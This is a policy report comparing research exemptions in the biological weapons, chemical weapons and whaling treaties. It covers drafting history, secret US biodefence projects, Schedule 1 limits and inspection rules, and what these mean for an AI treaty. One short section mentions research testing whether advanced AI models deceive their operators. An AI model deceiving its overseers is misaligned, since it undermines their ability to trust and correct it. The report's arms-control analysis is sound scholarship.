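# Research exemptions in weapons and whaling treaties, and their lessons for AI safety research

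## What a research exemption is and how three treaties use one

A research exemption is a rule that allows an otherwise banned activity when it serves research or protection. Treaties on both germ warfare and whaling contain such rules. Without them, most bans would stop work that even the ban's supporters want. For example, a state that has given up biological weapons still needs vaccines. Governments have used these exemptions honestly, stretched them, and sometimes used them to hide weapons programmes. The wording of an exemption and the means of checking how it is used can therefore matter as much as the ban.

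This report draws mostly on experience with the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

### Why a ban leaves room for research

Some of the reasons are practical. People who develop an anthrax vaccine have to grow anthrax bacteria, both to make the vaccine and to test whether vaccinated animals survive exposure. Testing gas masks, detectors and antidotes also requires some of the real chemical agents. Harmless substitutes are enough for much of the testing, but a filter that stops a substitute may still let a nerve agent through, so someone has to test the mask with the real agent before soldiers depend on it.

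The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law text) requires catch limits to be based on scientific findings, and Article VIII describes continuous collection of biological data as "indispensable to sound and constructive management of the whale fisheries". The drafters expected those data to come from the hunt itself, through factory ships and land stations. When governments later stopped commercial hunting, they also cut off a source of the data that might show whether hunting could safely resume.

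Exemptions also made the weapons treaties easier to agree on, since few governments with a large chemical or drug industry would have signed a treaty that crippled it. Both treaties treat peaceful work as a right. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections under the chemical treaty and publishes its text. Article VI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives each party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires parties to avoid hampering one another's economic development. Article X of the biological treaty, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) summarises it in *Biological Weapons Convention*, similarly gives parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

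### Dual use

A material, tool or finding is dual-use if it serves both permitted and forbidden ends. Saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, is one example. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 1, its most tightly controlled category, but laboratories need traces of it for diagnostic work. The parties later added a paragraph to the treaty letting a state send another party 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes without the usual 30 days' notice.

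The overlap in tools can extend to a whole industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, points out in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons, and lists this among the obstacles to verifying compliance with the treaty.

Findings are even harder to contain, because a reader can use them without owning the laboratory that produced them. In 2011 the virologists Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier submitted separate papers showing that the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that they publish only general conclusions and leave out their methods. By the end of March 2012, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the board had changed its mind and supported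 publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a revised version of Fouchier's. The board's specialists had the manuscripts and still reached two different answers in a little over three months. A treaty body judging a secretive state's laboratory would usually have much less information.

Permitted and forbidden work can therefore look alike. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory could both contain fermenters, freezers full of pathogens, test animals and staff in protective suits. They differ in what people intend to do with the product. Since nobody can inspect an intention directly, the drafters of both weapons treaties tied purpose to the types and quantities of material that a state holds. A diagnostic laboratory might need a few milligrams of a toxin, but not a warehouse full.

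In law, a general purpose criterion is a rule that bans things according to the purpose they serve. Unlike a fixed list, it covers agents that nobody has yet discovered, but it requires someone to judge the purpose.

The whaling treaty's own rules make it harder to tell research from commercial whaling by watching the hunt and the sale of the meat. Article VIII requires whales killed for research to be processed so far as practicable, and the government that issued the permit decides what happens to the proceeds. Meat from a whale killed for science can therefore lawfully be sold. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that such sales alone do not take a permit outside the exemption.

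The resemblance also means that honest laboratories can be accused of weapons work. In June 2022 Russia called for a meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention over its claim that the United States was funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief had already told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no such programme. But the convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories to check.

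### The three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 parties. The parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them as weapons. Work with a prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purpose stays lawful. Article I, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the text, does not mention research, although people often describe the convention as banning weapons research.

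No inspectorate checks any of this. The parties have agreed to submit yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, which a small Implementation Support Unit compiles and distributes. A party with doubts can consult the others or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Governments have been trying to agree on stronger measures since 1991. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), reported on a working group that met in August 2026 with compliance and verification still on its agenda. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for the 2027 review conference.

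The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its ban reaches further. Besides developing, making and keeping chemical weapons, parties may not use them or make military preparations to use them, and they must destroy the stocks and production facilities they have. The treaty's list of permitted purposes has four parts:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful work
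- protective purposes, meaning work on defences such as masks, detectors and antidotes
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

States declare their relevant chemicals and facilities every year to the OPCW in The Hague, and inspectors from its Technical Secretariat visit sites to check the declarations. If doubts remain, they go to an Executive Council of 41 states, which can ask the state concerned to fix the problem and can refer grave cases to the United Nations. Schedule 1 chemicals are also capped at one tonne per state. The treaty allows states to make these chemicals at several kinds of facility besides the main one, the "single small-scale facility", though accounts of the treaty sometimes imply that only one site is allowed.

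Governments adopted the whaling convention in Washington on 2 December 1946 to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The catch rules are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-fourths majority, though a government can exempt itself from an amendment by objecting in time. In 1982 the commission used this power to adopt a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero, and it still stands. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reported that all 89 member governments attended the commission's meeting in Hobart that autumn, where a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling failed to reach a vote.

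The exemption is the special permit, which a government grants to its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research. The government sets the number of whales and the other conditions as it "thinks fit", and must report each permit to the commission. The commission's Scientific Committee reviews and comments on proposed permits, but the convention gives it no power to refuse one. Special permits predate the moratorium. The International Court of Justice noted that a 1937 whaling agreement already provided for them. Commercial whaling was lawful then, so a research permit gave a whaler little that an ordinary licence did not. After the moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero, a government bound by those limits could use special permits to keep its ships catching whales.

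Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1986 and began research whaling in the Antarctic the following season. The International Court of Justice ruled against its later Antarctic programme in 2014. Japan's special-permit whaling ended in 2019, when the country left the convention, according to the US agency NOAA Fisheries (*International Whaling Commission*).

| Treaty | What makes work exempt | Limit on the amount | Who checks |
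|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A peaceful purpose, including protection | No figure; types and quantities must fit the purpose | No inspectorate; parties exchange yearly returns |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A purpose on the treaty's list | The same test of types and quantities, plus numerical caps for Schedule 1 chemicals | OPCW inspectors |
| Whaling convention | A special permit for scientific research | The number that the permitting government chooses | The government that issues the permit; the Scientific Committee only comments |

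The exemptions also differ in legal form. The weapons treaties define what is forbidden partly by purpose, so a toxic chemical that a state holds for a permitted purpose, in an amount that fits that purpose, is not a chemical weapon. The drafters added a stricter rule for Schedule 1 chemicals, which a state may make or keep only if it meets every one of a set of conditions. Killing whales under a permit is the kind of killing that the moratorium forbids, but a valid permit exempts it from all of the convention's rules. For most of the convention's history, the government that wanted the whales decided whether the permit was valid.

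The chemical treaty has both quantity limits and inspectors, which is some reason to rank it above the others in the table, but the difference is partly due to what each treaty covers. A stock of nerve agent doesn't grow unless someone makes more, which takes precursors and equipment that inspectors can look for. Bacteria reproduce, so a cap on the size of a culture collection would do little to limit what a state could grow from it. A drafter therefore could not copy the chemical caps into the biological treaty and expect them to work as well.

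### Why the question has reached AI

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would ban the use of AI to improve AI, for fear that humans could lose control of the process. Such a ban has to specify which safety research may continue, and much of that research is dual-use. Testing whether an advanced model would deceive its operators requires an advanced model, much as a gas-mask maker needs the real chemical agent. Some methods also serve both safety and commercial purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and then became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. If a treaty exempted "safety research" and let each developer decide what qualified, developers would be in much the same position as a whaling government issuing permits to its own fleet.

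### The drafter's tasks

Anyone who has to write or police a research exemption faces a series of decisions, and the treaties offer evidence on each:

1. Define the exempt purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does in a single clause.
2. Limit the amount of material and the places where people may work with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on this.
3. Decide who grants permits and who reviews them. Scientific whaling before 2014 is the main test of leaving both largely to the interested government.
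4. Choose a standard of review, the test by which a court or reviewer judges another body's decision that a programme is research.
5. Collect declarations, and work out how far to trust them where nobody inspects, as in defensive biology.
6. Plan for a state that runs a secret weapons programme behind permitted work.
7. Settle what happens after someone finds a breach.

Anyone drafting an exemption for AI also has to review what existing laws and draft treaties exempt, then write a clause that lets safety research continue without exempting other work that is labeled safety research.

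## Defining the exempt purpose in the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention states the ban and its exemption in a single sentence. Each party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. The first paragraph covers biological agents and toxins, and exempts those that a state can justify by a peaceful purpose. The second covers weapons and delivery equipment, and has no exemption. This difference became important in 2001, when journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that its lawyers had approved the work as defensive.

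### What each phrase does

The words "never in any circumstances" rule out retaliation in kind, so a party that suffers a germ attack still may not make germ weapons of its own. Rissanen recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that some states had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an earlier ban on using germ weapons in war, on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, takes the phrase to mean that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention gave up such conditions.

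The list of verbs leaves out "use" as well as research. At their 1996 review conference, the parties declared that use would violate the convention. Anyone experimenting on a pathogen has to acquire or keep some of it, so the test in Article I still applies to laboratory samples. The test does not cover work done only on a computer. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* gives the example of US scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory who simulated smallpox releases in model cities. Enemark considers this lawful, although one of the scientists told a newspaper that terrorists could use the simulations as a recipe.

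The first paragraph of Article I covers microbes, other biological agents, and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it includes toxins that chemists synthesise as well as those that bacteria make. A state breaks the rule if it holds them "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and it must justify both the type and the quantity. A vaccine maker may keep a dangerous bacterium and still breach Article I by growing far more than the vaccine requires. If a strain has no peaceful use, holding any amount of it is unlawful.

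Article I sets no numerical limit on the quantity of any agent. A single limit could hardly suit every laboratory, since making vaccine for thousands of people can require growing the pathogen in bulk.

The exempt purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to Tuzmukhamedov, the first two may cover vaccines, antidotes, treatments, protective gear and filtration systems. The convention does not define "peaceful", and Article I does not name anyone to decide whether a justification is good enough. Each government therefore judges the justifications for its own laboratories' work, and other governments have to dispute those judgements afterwards.

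The second paragraph bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" if they are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It doesn't set a test of quantity or mention protection. As Enemark points out, the treaty, read literally, lets a party keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but not a single anthrax bomb, even in a state museum.

### From the British draft to the final text

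Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in August 1968, when several governments still wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, quotes a British working paper that went further on research than any later text. It would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons. It would also have opened research that might arouse suspicion to civil health authorities, to international investigators if necessary and, as far as national security and commercial secrets allowed, to the public.

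Britain's full draft treaty followed on 10 July 1969. The draft, reproduced in CBW Events's *July 2019 selections* (2019), kept the ban on weapons research but replaced access to laboratories with complaints to the United Nations. It also introduced the phrase "types and in quantities".

The British draft did not mention toxins. In April 1970 Sweden suggested adding them, and that July Britain accepted a US amendment to do so (NZPA-Reuter, *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*). The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate biological treaty in March 1971. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical drafts (text in Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971). The UN General Assembly approved the final version on 16 December.

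| Element | British draft, July 1969 | US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | Producing or acquiring | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining | The same five acts, "never in any circumstances" |
| Toxins | Not mentioned | Included | Included, "whatever their origin or method of production" |
| Exempt purpose | An "independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes" | "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
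| Equipment | Banned if its "purpose" is to facilitate hostile use | Banned if "designed" for hostile use | Banned if "designed" for hostile use |
| Research | Banned if "aimed at production" of banned items | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The negotiators added "protective" late. Without it, a government could still have called a vaccine prophylactic, but it would have had to defend masks and detectors under the vaguer heading of "other peaceful purposes". The negotiators also dropped the word "independent". If they had kept it, a critic could have argued that a dangerous strain has no independent justification when a laboratory makes it only to test a defence against that strain.

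Leitenberg attributes the loss of the research clause to the US and Soviet diplomats who drafted the 1971 text. Critics of a suspicious programme could have cited the clause before any development began, but they would still have had to argue about purpose, because they would have had to show what the research was "aimed at".

For equipment, the negotiators changed the test from a device's "purpose" to what it was "designed" to do. The change fits the view that they wanted a stricter rule for weapons than for germs, but the drafts alone do not show why they made it.

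### How the United States defined defensive work

President Nixon gave up germ weapons on 25 November 1969, while governments were still discussing the British draft. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, put the decision into a top secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) (NSDM 35). It confined the US biological programme to research and development "for defensive purposes", such as immunization and safety measures. But it did not rule out research into those offensive aspects of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

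The reason for the addition was that a laboratory that knows nothing about how an attacker might use a germ will struggle to design a detector or choose a vaccine. A government study that supported the decision, quoted by Leitenberg, acknowledged that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. It distinguished defensive programmes, which emphasise basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, from offensive ones, which emphasise mass production and weapons work. Kissinger's order did not draw this distinction or specify which offensive studies were necessary. A Pentagon press statement in January 2002 left out the addition altogether, asserting that the United States had ceased "all offensive biological research" in November 1969, which the order did not require.

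In December 1975, nine months after the convention took effect, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft issued a memorandum that defined permitted work more narrowly. Such work included studies of vulnerability, and the development and testing of masks, filters, detectors and decontamination systems. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, describes the memorandum in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), and notes that it did not authorise anyone to create new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess a threat.

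Officials still described the limits this way in 1989, less than a decade before the CIA commissioned a bomblet. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, quotes an environmental statement from that year in which the Pentagon said the biological defence programme "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones". Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that the convention clearly prohibited work on weapons delivery systems.

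### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001, disclosed three secret projects. Officials described the projects as threat assessment, meaning the government imitated an enemy's steps to understand the danger.

The CIA began a project called Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, small bombs for spreading germs, and it wanted to know how much harm they could do. After its spies failed to obtain one, the CIA had a replica built, and the contractor Battelle tested it with simulants, harmless substances that behave like the real germs. Intelligence officials said that the device had no fuse and lacked other parts of a working bomb. The White House learned of the project after it had started.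 A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which concluded that the project did not violate the treaty. After the tests, officials argued again about its legality without reaching agreement. The CIA ended the project in 2000.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ran Bacchus in 1999 and 2000 to find out whether terrorists could assemble a germ factory from commercial parts without any government noticing. Its staff built a small working plant in the Nevada desert and used it to produce simulants. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held the day the story appeared, spokesperson Victoria Clarke stressed that the plant had made no real biological agents. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the project, according to Miller and colleagues.

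The Defense Intelligence Agency ran Jefferson, a wider effort to avoid surprise from chemical and biological weapons. The disputed part was a plan to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a 1997 journal article. They had reported that the strain defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the different vaccine it was giving American soldiers would work against it. US officials had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one.

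Accounts disagree on how far this work got. Enemark writes that Jefferson reproduced the strain in early 2001. But that September, Clarke told reporters that nobody in the United States had made it, and that the Pentagon planned to go ahead once the legal reviews and congressional briefings were complete. The newspaper story also described a plan awaiting final approval, so Enemark's claim looks mistaken.

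The United States had declared none of the three projects in its yearly returns to the other parties. Those returns were legally voluntary, and omitting a project did not make the project a breach of Article I. But the omissions made it harder for other governments to believe the claim that the projects had a peaceful purpose.

### Was the bomblet legal?

Under the first paragraph of Article I alone, the CIA would have had a strong case that Clear Vision was permitted. The testers used harmless simulants, and they had a protective reason for doing so.

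The second paragraph is a bigger problem. The agency answered in part that an incomplete model could not have served as a weapon. That addresses the word "weapons", but the paragraph also bans "equipment" and "means of delivery", and a bomblet without a fuse might well be either. A State Department official argued at the time that the ban covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

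The CIA's lawyers held that the treaty permitted the project mainly because its aim was defensive. In 2001 a Bush administration official told the *New York Times* that the treaty allowed research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". This reading applies the first paragraph's exemption to the second paragraph, where the drafters did not put it.

A government lawyer could make a better argument from the text. The second paragraph bans only devices "designed" for hostile purposes, and the makers of the CIA's replica designed it for a test. The paragraph also refers to "such agents", meaning agents without a peaceful justification, and the replica held only simulants.

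Critics replied that "designed" describes the object and that the builder's motives are irrelevant. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle used to stir paint. The owner's purpose is peaceful, but the rifle is still designed for shooting. A copy of a Soviet germ bomblet has a design that suits hostile use, whoever builds it and whatever they put inside. A group of non-governmental organisations took the same position in a draft code of conduct given to the convention's parties in November 2002. Rosenberg, who published the code with comments, explains why the drafters might have wanted a stricter rule for devices than for germs. Germs have many peaceful uses, while most devices for spreading them as weapons have none. If a state could build the devices and keep the germs, both for defence, it could assemble all the parts of a weapon without admitting to a breach.

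Statements by James Leonard, who led the US delegation in the original negotiations, support both sides. According to Enemark, Leonard explained that the negotiators never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence, for much the same reason Rosenberg gives. But when reporters described the secret projects to him in 2001, Leonard called them "foolish, but not illegal" and said the specifics could justify research even on munitions.

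The critics' reading is better because the drafters wrote an exemption for protection into one paragraph and omitted it from the next, and the CIA's interpretation gives that omission no effect. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, formerly the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, called the government's view a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. Still, no court or treaty body ruled on the question, and "designed to use" is loose enough that competent lawyers could disagree about it. Adding a few words, such as "including for protective purposes", would have ruled out the CIA's main defence.

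US domestic law may have encouraged the wider reading. A 1990 statute made biological weapons a crime, but its definition of "for use as a weapon" excludes any agent, toxin "or delivery system" held for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no such exemption for delivery systems. Enemark suggests that the statute's wording may have led officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate. Anyone negotiating an exemption therefore has to watch how national legislatures copy it.

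### Purpose and intent

In 1997 the Pentagon warned that genetic engineers might alter a harmless microbe to produce a toxin. A list of dangerous germs drawn up in 1971 would have missed such a microbe, but the general purpose criterion in Article I covers it. The criterion bans making the microbe as a weapon but allows a scientist to make it for a medical reason.

The drawback is that the same organism can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. Enemark compares two readings of the anthrax strain case. Under a hostile reading, a strain that defeats a vaccine is of a type with no peaceful purpose, however little of it exists. Under the other, which Enemark thinks fairer, a government that copies a known strain to check its vaccine has a protective purpose. The planned amount was reportedly one gram or less, which supports the second reading, but no rule makes one gram acceptable.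 When a reporter asked how much the Pentagon would produce, Clarke replied that the convention "does make clear" that it allows small, limited quantities of a known agent, though Article I contains no such phrase. Clarke promised to look for a better definition.

Outsiders judging the purpose of research tend to rely on what they already think of the country. In a 1970 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Leitenberg examined whether anyone could tell offensive from defensive research. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that the answer depended largely on what the observer knew or suspected about the national programme as a whole. He admitted that this was circular, since the individual experiments were supposed to be evidence about the programme.

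The 2001 projects raised the same difficulty. Former Clinton administration officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three. *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) reported a Russian munitions official's claim that developing a new anthrax strain would violate the ban, although the strain came from a Russian laboratory. In 2005 the US State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme and cited published Chinese military studies of bacteria in aerosols, while American agencies were planning aerosol studies of their own. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both called their weapons programmes defensive, so a government's word is not enough to establish that its research is defensive, but a rival's suspicion is also poor evidence that it is not.

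Some of this trouble comes from reading Article I as a test of what officials privately intend. Under its first paragraph, the type and quantity of an agent must have a justification, which a reviewer can examine without knowing those intentions. If a laboratory claims to be testing a vaccine, the reviewer can ask whether the test needs this strain and this much of it. The International Court of Justice later took a comparable approach to Japan's whaling, examining whether the programme's design fitted its stated scientific aims. A laboratory could still pass such a review and misuse the results, but a sincere statement of good intentions would not be enough to pass.

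The reviewer could also ask for evidence that the threat exists. Gerald Parker, who directed threat analysis at the US Department of Homeland Security, described a similar rule in an interview that Tucker quotes in the Arms Control Association reader. Parker said that his department would not make organisms more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might have to examine such a change if validated information indicated that someone else had already made it. The 2002 draft code went further and called for governments to stop making any new agent for threat assessment, on the grounds that there are too many possible variations to guess.

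Such a threat rule would have allowed the anthrax plan only if a published experiment counted as enough evidence. US agencies seem to have differed on whether it did. The CIA drew up the first plans to copy the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the project, and Pentagon lawyers found that it complied with the treaty. Article I did not require either agency to produce evidence of a threat.

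## Limiting the amount and the place in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government judges for itself how much of a germ its peaceful work needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test for toxic chemicals in general. For Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve and blister agents, it also sets fixed limits on how much a state may have and where it may make them. These limits are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US government publishes on its US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

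### One tonne per state

A state may make, acquire, keep, transfer or use a Schedule 1 chemical only if it meets four conditions:

- It applies the chemical to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It strictly limits the types and quantities to what those purposes can justify.
- It never has more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for those purposes at any one time.
- It acquires no more than 1 tonne for them in any year, counting production, transfers from other states and anything it takes out of old weapons stocks.

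These purposes leave out industry and agriculture, so a pesticide maker may use many poisonous chemicals as ingredients, but not one from Schedule 1.

A state can break the limit on holdings while keeping to the limit on yearly acquisition, or the other way round. If a state starts the year with 800 kg and makes another 300 kg without using any, it has acquired well under a tonne that year, but it now holds 1.1 tonnes and has broken the treaty. If another state starts with none, makes 600 kg, uses all of it in tests and then makes 600 kg more in the same year, it never holds more than 600 kg, but it has also broken the treaty because it has acquired 1.2 tonnes.

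The same one-tonne ceiling applies to every state and covers all Schedule 1 chemicals together. The United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents for destruction after they joined. A tonne is tiny compared with those Cold War arsenals, but it is still a large amount of nerve agent.

For a government with an honest protective programme, the duty to justify its quantities will usually be stricter than the one-tonne ceiling. If it needs 3 kg to test its army's masks, it may not keep 900 kg just because that is less than a tonne. But the ceiling is easier to enforce, because in the most extreme cases other governments don't have to argue about how much the state needs. An inspector with accurate figures can establish that a state has 1.1 tonnes, while showing that 900 kg is too much requires an argument about how many masks the army has and how it tests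 them.

### Where a state may make them

With three exceptions, a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must do so at a single small-scale facility. Without a special provision, this facility would be illegal, because the treaty requires parties to destroy chemical weapons production facilities and defines them to include almost any plant built since 1946 to make a Schedule 1 chemical. The definition in the OPCW's text therefore explicitly excludes the single small-scale facility, along with any plant with a capacity of less than a tonne a year.

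The annex bans production lines set up for continuous operation at the single small-scale facility, so staff have to work in batches. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. These limits slow down anyone trying to build up a large stock. Inspectors can also measure the vessels directly, whereas they have to rely largely on the plant's records to find out how much it made in the past year.

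The exceptions allow production elsewhere in smaller amounts:

| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | How many a state may have | Declared to the OPCW and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | No separate limit; the national tonne applies | One | Yes |
| Additional protective site | Protective | 10 kg | One | Yes |
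| Larger research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg at each | No fixed number | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g at each | No fixed number | No |

A state may open any number of research, medical and pharmaceutical sites, but only one site for protective purposes besides the single small-scale facility. A defence ministry therefore could not make 50 kg of nerve agent by spreading the work over five sites with 10 kg each.

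The thresholds leave a small gap. Small laboratories must make less than 100 g, and the larger research sites are for more than 100 g, so a chemist who needs exactly 100 g fits neither rule and would apparently have to use the single small-scale facility. The gap is unlikely to affect many people, but anyone drafting two adjoining thresholds can avoid it by writing "100 g or more" in the upper one.

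### Five requests in one year

Suppose that officials in one country receive five requests in the same year, all to make the same Schedule 1 chemical.

| Request | Where the work can go ahead | Does the OPCW receive a declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g for a drug study | A small laboratory | No |
| 60 g for testing masks | The additional protective site or the single small-scale facility | Yes |
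| 400 g for pharmacy | A larger pharmaceutical site or the single small-scale facility | Yes |
| 8 kg for protection | The additional protective site or the single small-scale facility | Yes |
| 30 kg for protection | The single small-scale facility, because the amount is over 10 kg | Yes |

The five requests total 38.52 kg, less than 4% of the one-tonne national ceiling. If that ceiling were the only limit, chemists could do all of this work in any laboratory. The rules on place confine the larger amounts, and all production for protective purposes, to sites that inspectors visit.

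The additional protective site is allowed to make both the 60 g for masks and the 8 kg, which total 8.06 kg. If the 8 kg request rose to 11 kg halfway through the year, the officials would have to move at least part of the production to the single small-scale facility.

The two requests are each for 60 g of the same chemical, but different rules apply because the purposes differ. A laboratory doing both projects could make the 60 g for the drug study on its own premises without telling the OPCW, but it would have to get the 60 g for the mask test from one of the two protective sites. The annex sets no minimum for protective work, so even 1 g would have to come from a declared site.

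The laboratory could still test the mask itself, because these rules restrict where people make the chemical and the annex does not confine its use to the declared sites. The single small-scale facility could make the 60 g and send it to the laboratory. The state would include the shipment in its yearly declaration, with the quantity, recipient and purpose. A site that only uses the chemical does not have to make its own declaration under Part VI, so inspectors would know about the mask laboratory mainly from the producer's paperwork.

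The drafters may have been stricter about protective work because defence ministries usually run it, and their staff are among the people best placed to turn an agent into a weapon. But the stricter rule gives a laboratory a reason to describe protective work as something else. The treaty defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons", but its main list of definitions does not explain what counts as research or medicine. A university developing an antidote to nerve agents could plausibly call the project medical and make up to 99 g of the agent a year without a declaration. If the project counts as protective, the university is not allowed to make any. National officials have to decide which category applies, and the OPCW might never learn that the question came up.

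### Notices, declarations and inspections

Each state approves its own sites, and Part VI gives the OPCW no power to decide that a country doesn't need one. The state must give the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before a new site starts work. For the single small-scale facility, that includes an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams. The state must give the same notice of planned changes. Before the site opens, it must also conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out the inspection procedures. The parties to the convention approve a model for these agreements, which limits how far a government can bargain for weak terms.

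If a government wants to open a site on 1 January 2028, it must send the OPCW a technical description of the site by early July 2027. By about 2 October, it must declare how much of each chemical it expects the site to make in 2028, and for what purpose. By 31 March 2029, it must report what the site actually did in 2028. The OPCW therefore gets a forecast and a report for every year, and can ask why, for example, a site that planned to make 2 kg made 9 kg.

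The yearly account covers how much of each chemical the site made, used and sent elsewhere, the most it stored at any time, and how much it had left at the end of the year. Inspectors can check these figures against one another. For example, if the single small-scale facility started the year with 2 kg of an agent, made 8 kg, used 6.5 kg in tests and sent 0.5 kg elsewhere, it should have 3 kg left. If inspectors find only 2.5 kg in the store, someone has to explain the difference.

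Consumption is the hardest figure to check, because a test can use up the chemical. If an employee diverted half a kilogram and recorded it as used, the sums would still balance, and inspectors would need to examine the test records to find the diversion. Production is somewhat easier to check, because the state also has to declare certain ingredients that went into the product. A site that used far more of them than its reported output requires may have made more than it reported.

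At the single small-scale facility, inspectors verify that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. At the other declared sites, they also check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical and that nobody diverts the product.

Oddly, the rules include no explicit check on need at the site that can make the most. The state must still limit its quantities there to what its purposes can justify. But a government that made 700 kg when 7 kg would do could truthfully tell the inspectors that it had declared every gram and stayed under the ceiling. Other governments would then have to dispute the excess themselves, for instance in the OPCW's Executive Council. A drafter copying these rules could easily fix this by giving inspectors the same aims at every site.

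Part VI also lets a state transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party, and only for the four permitted purposes. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, and both have to report the transfer again in their yearly declarations, so the OPCW can compare the two accounts. The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country, where the original supplier could lose track of it. The annex also bans parties from making, acquiring, keeping or using Schedule 1 chemicals in countries that have not joined the treaty, so a state can't avoid the limits by setting up a laboratory in one.

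### The sites and inspections on record

Few governments plan work at declared Schedule 1 sites. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that had declared planned activities and production for 2026. They include the United States, China, India, Iran and Britain, as well as smaller countries such as Slovakia and Singapore. One state can have several sites, so there may be more than 24 sites.

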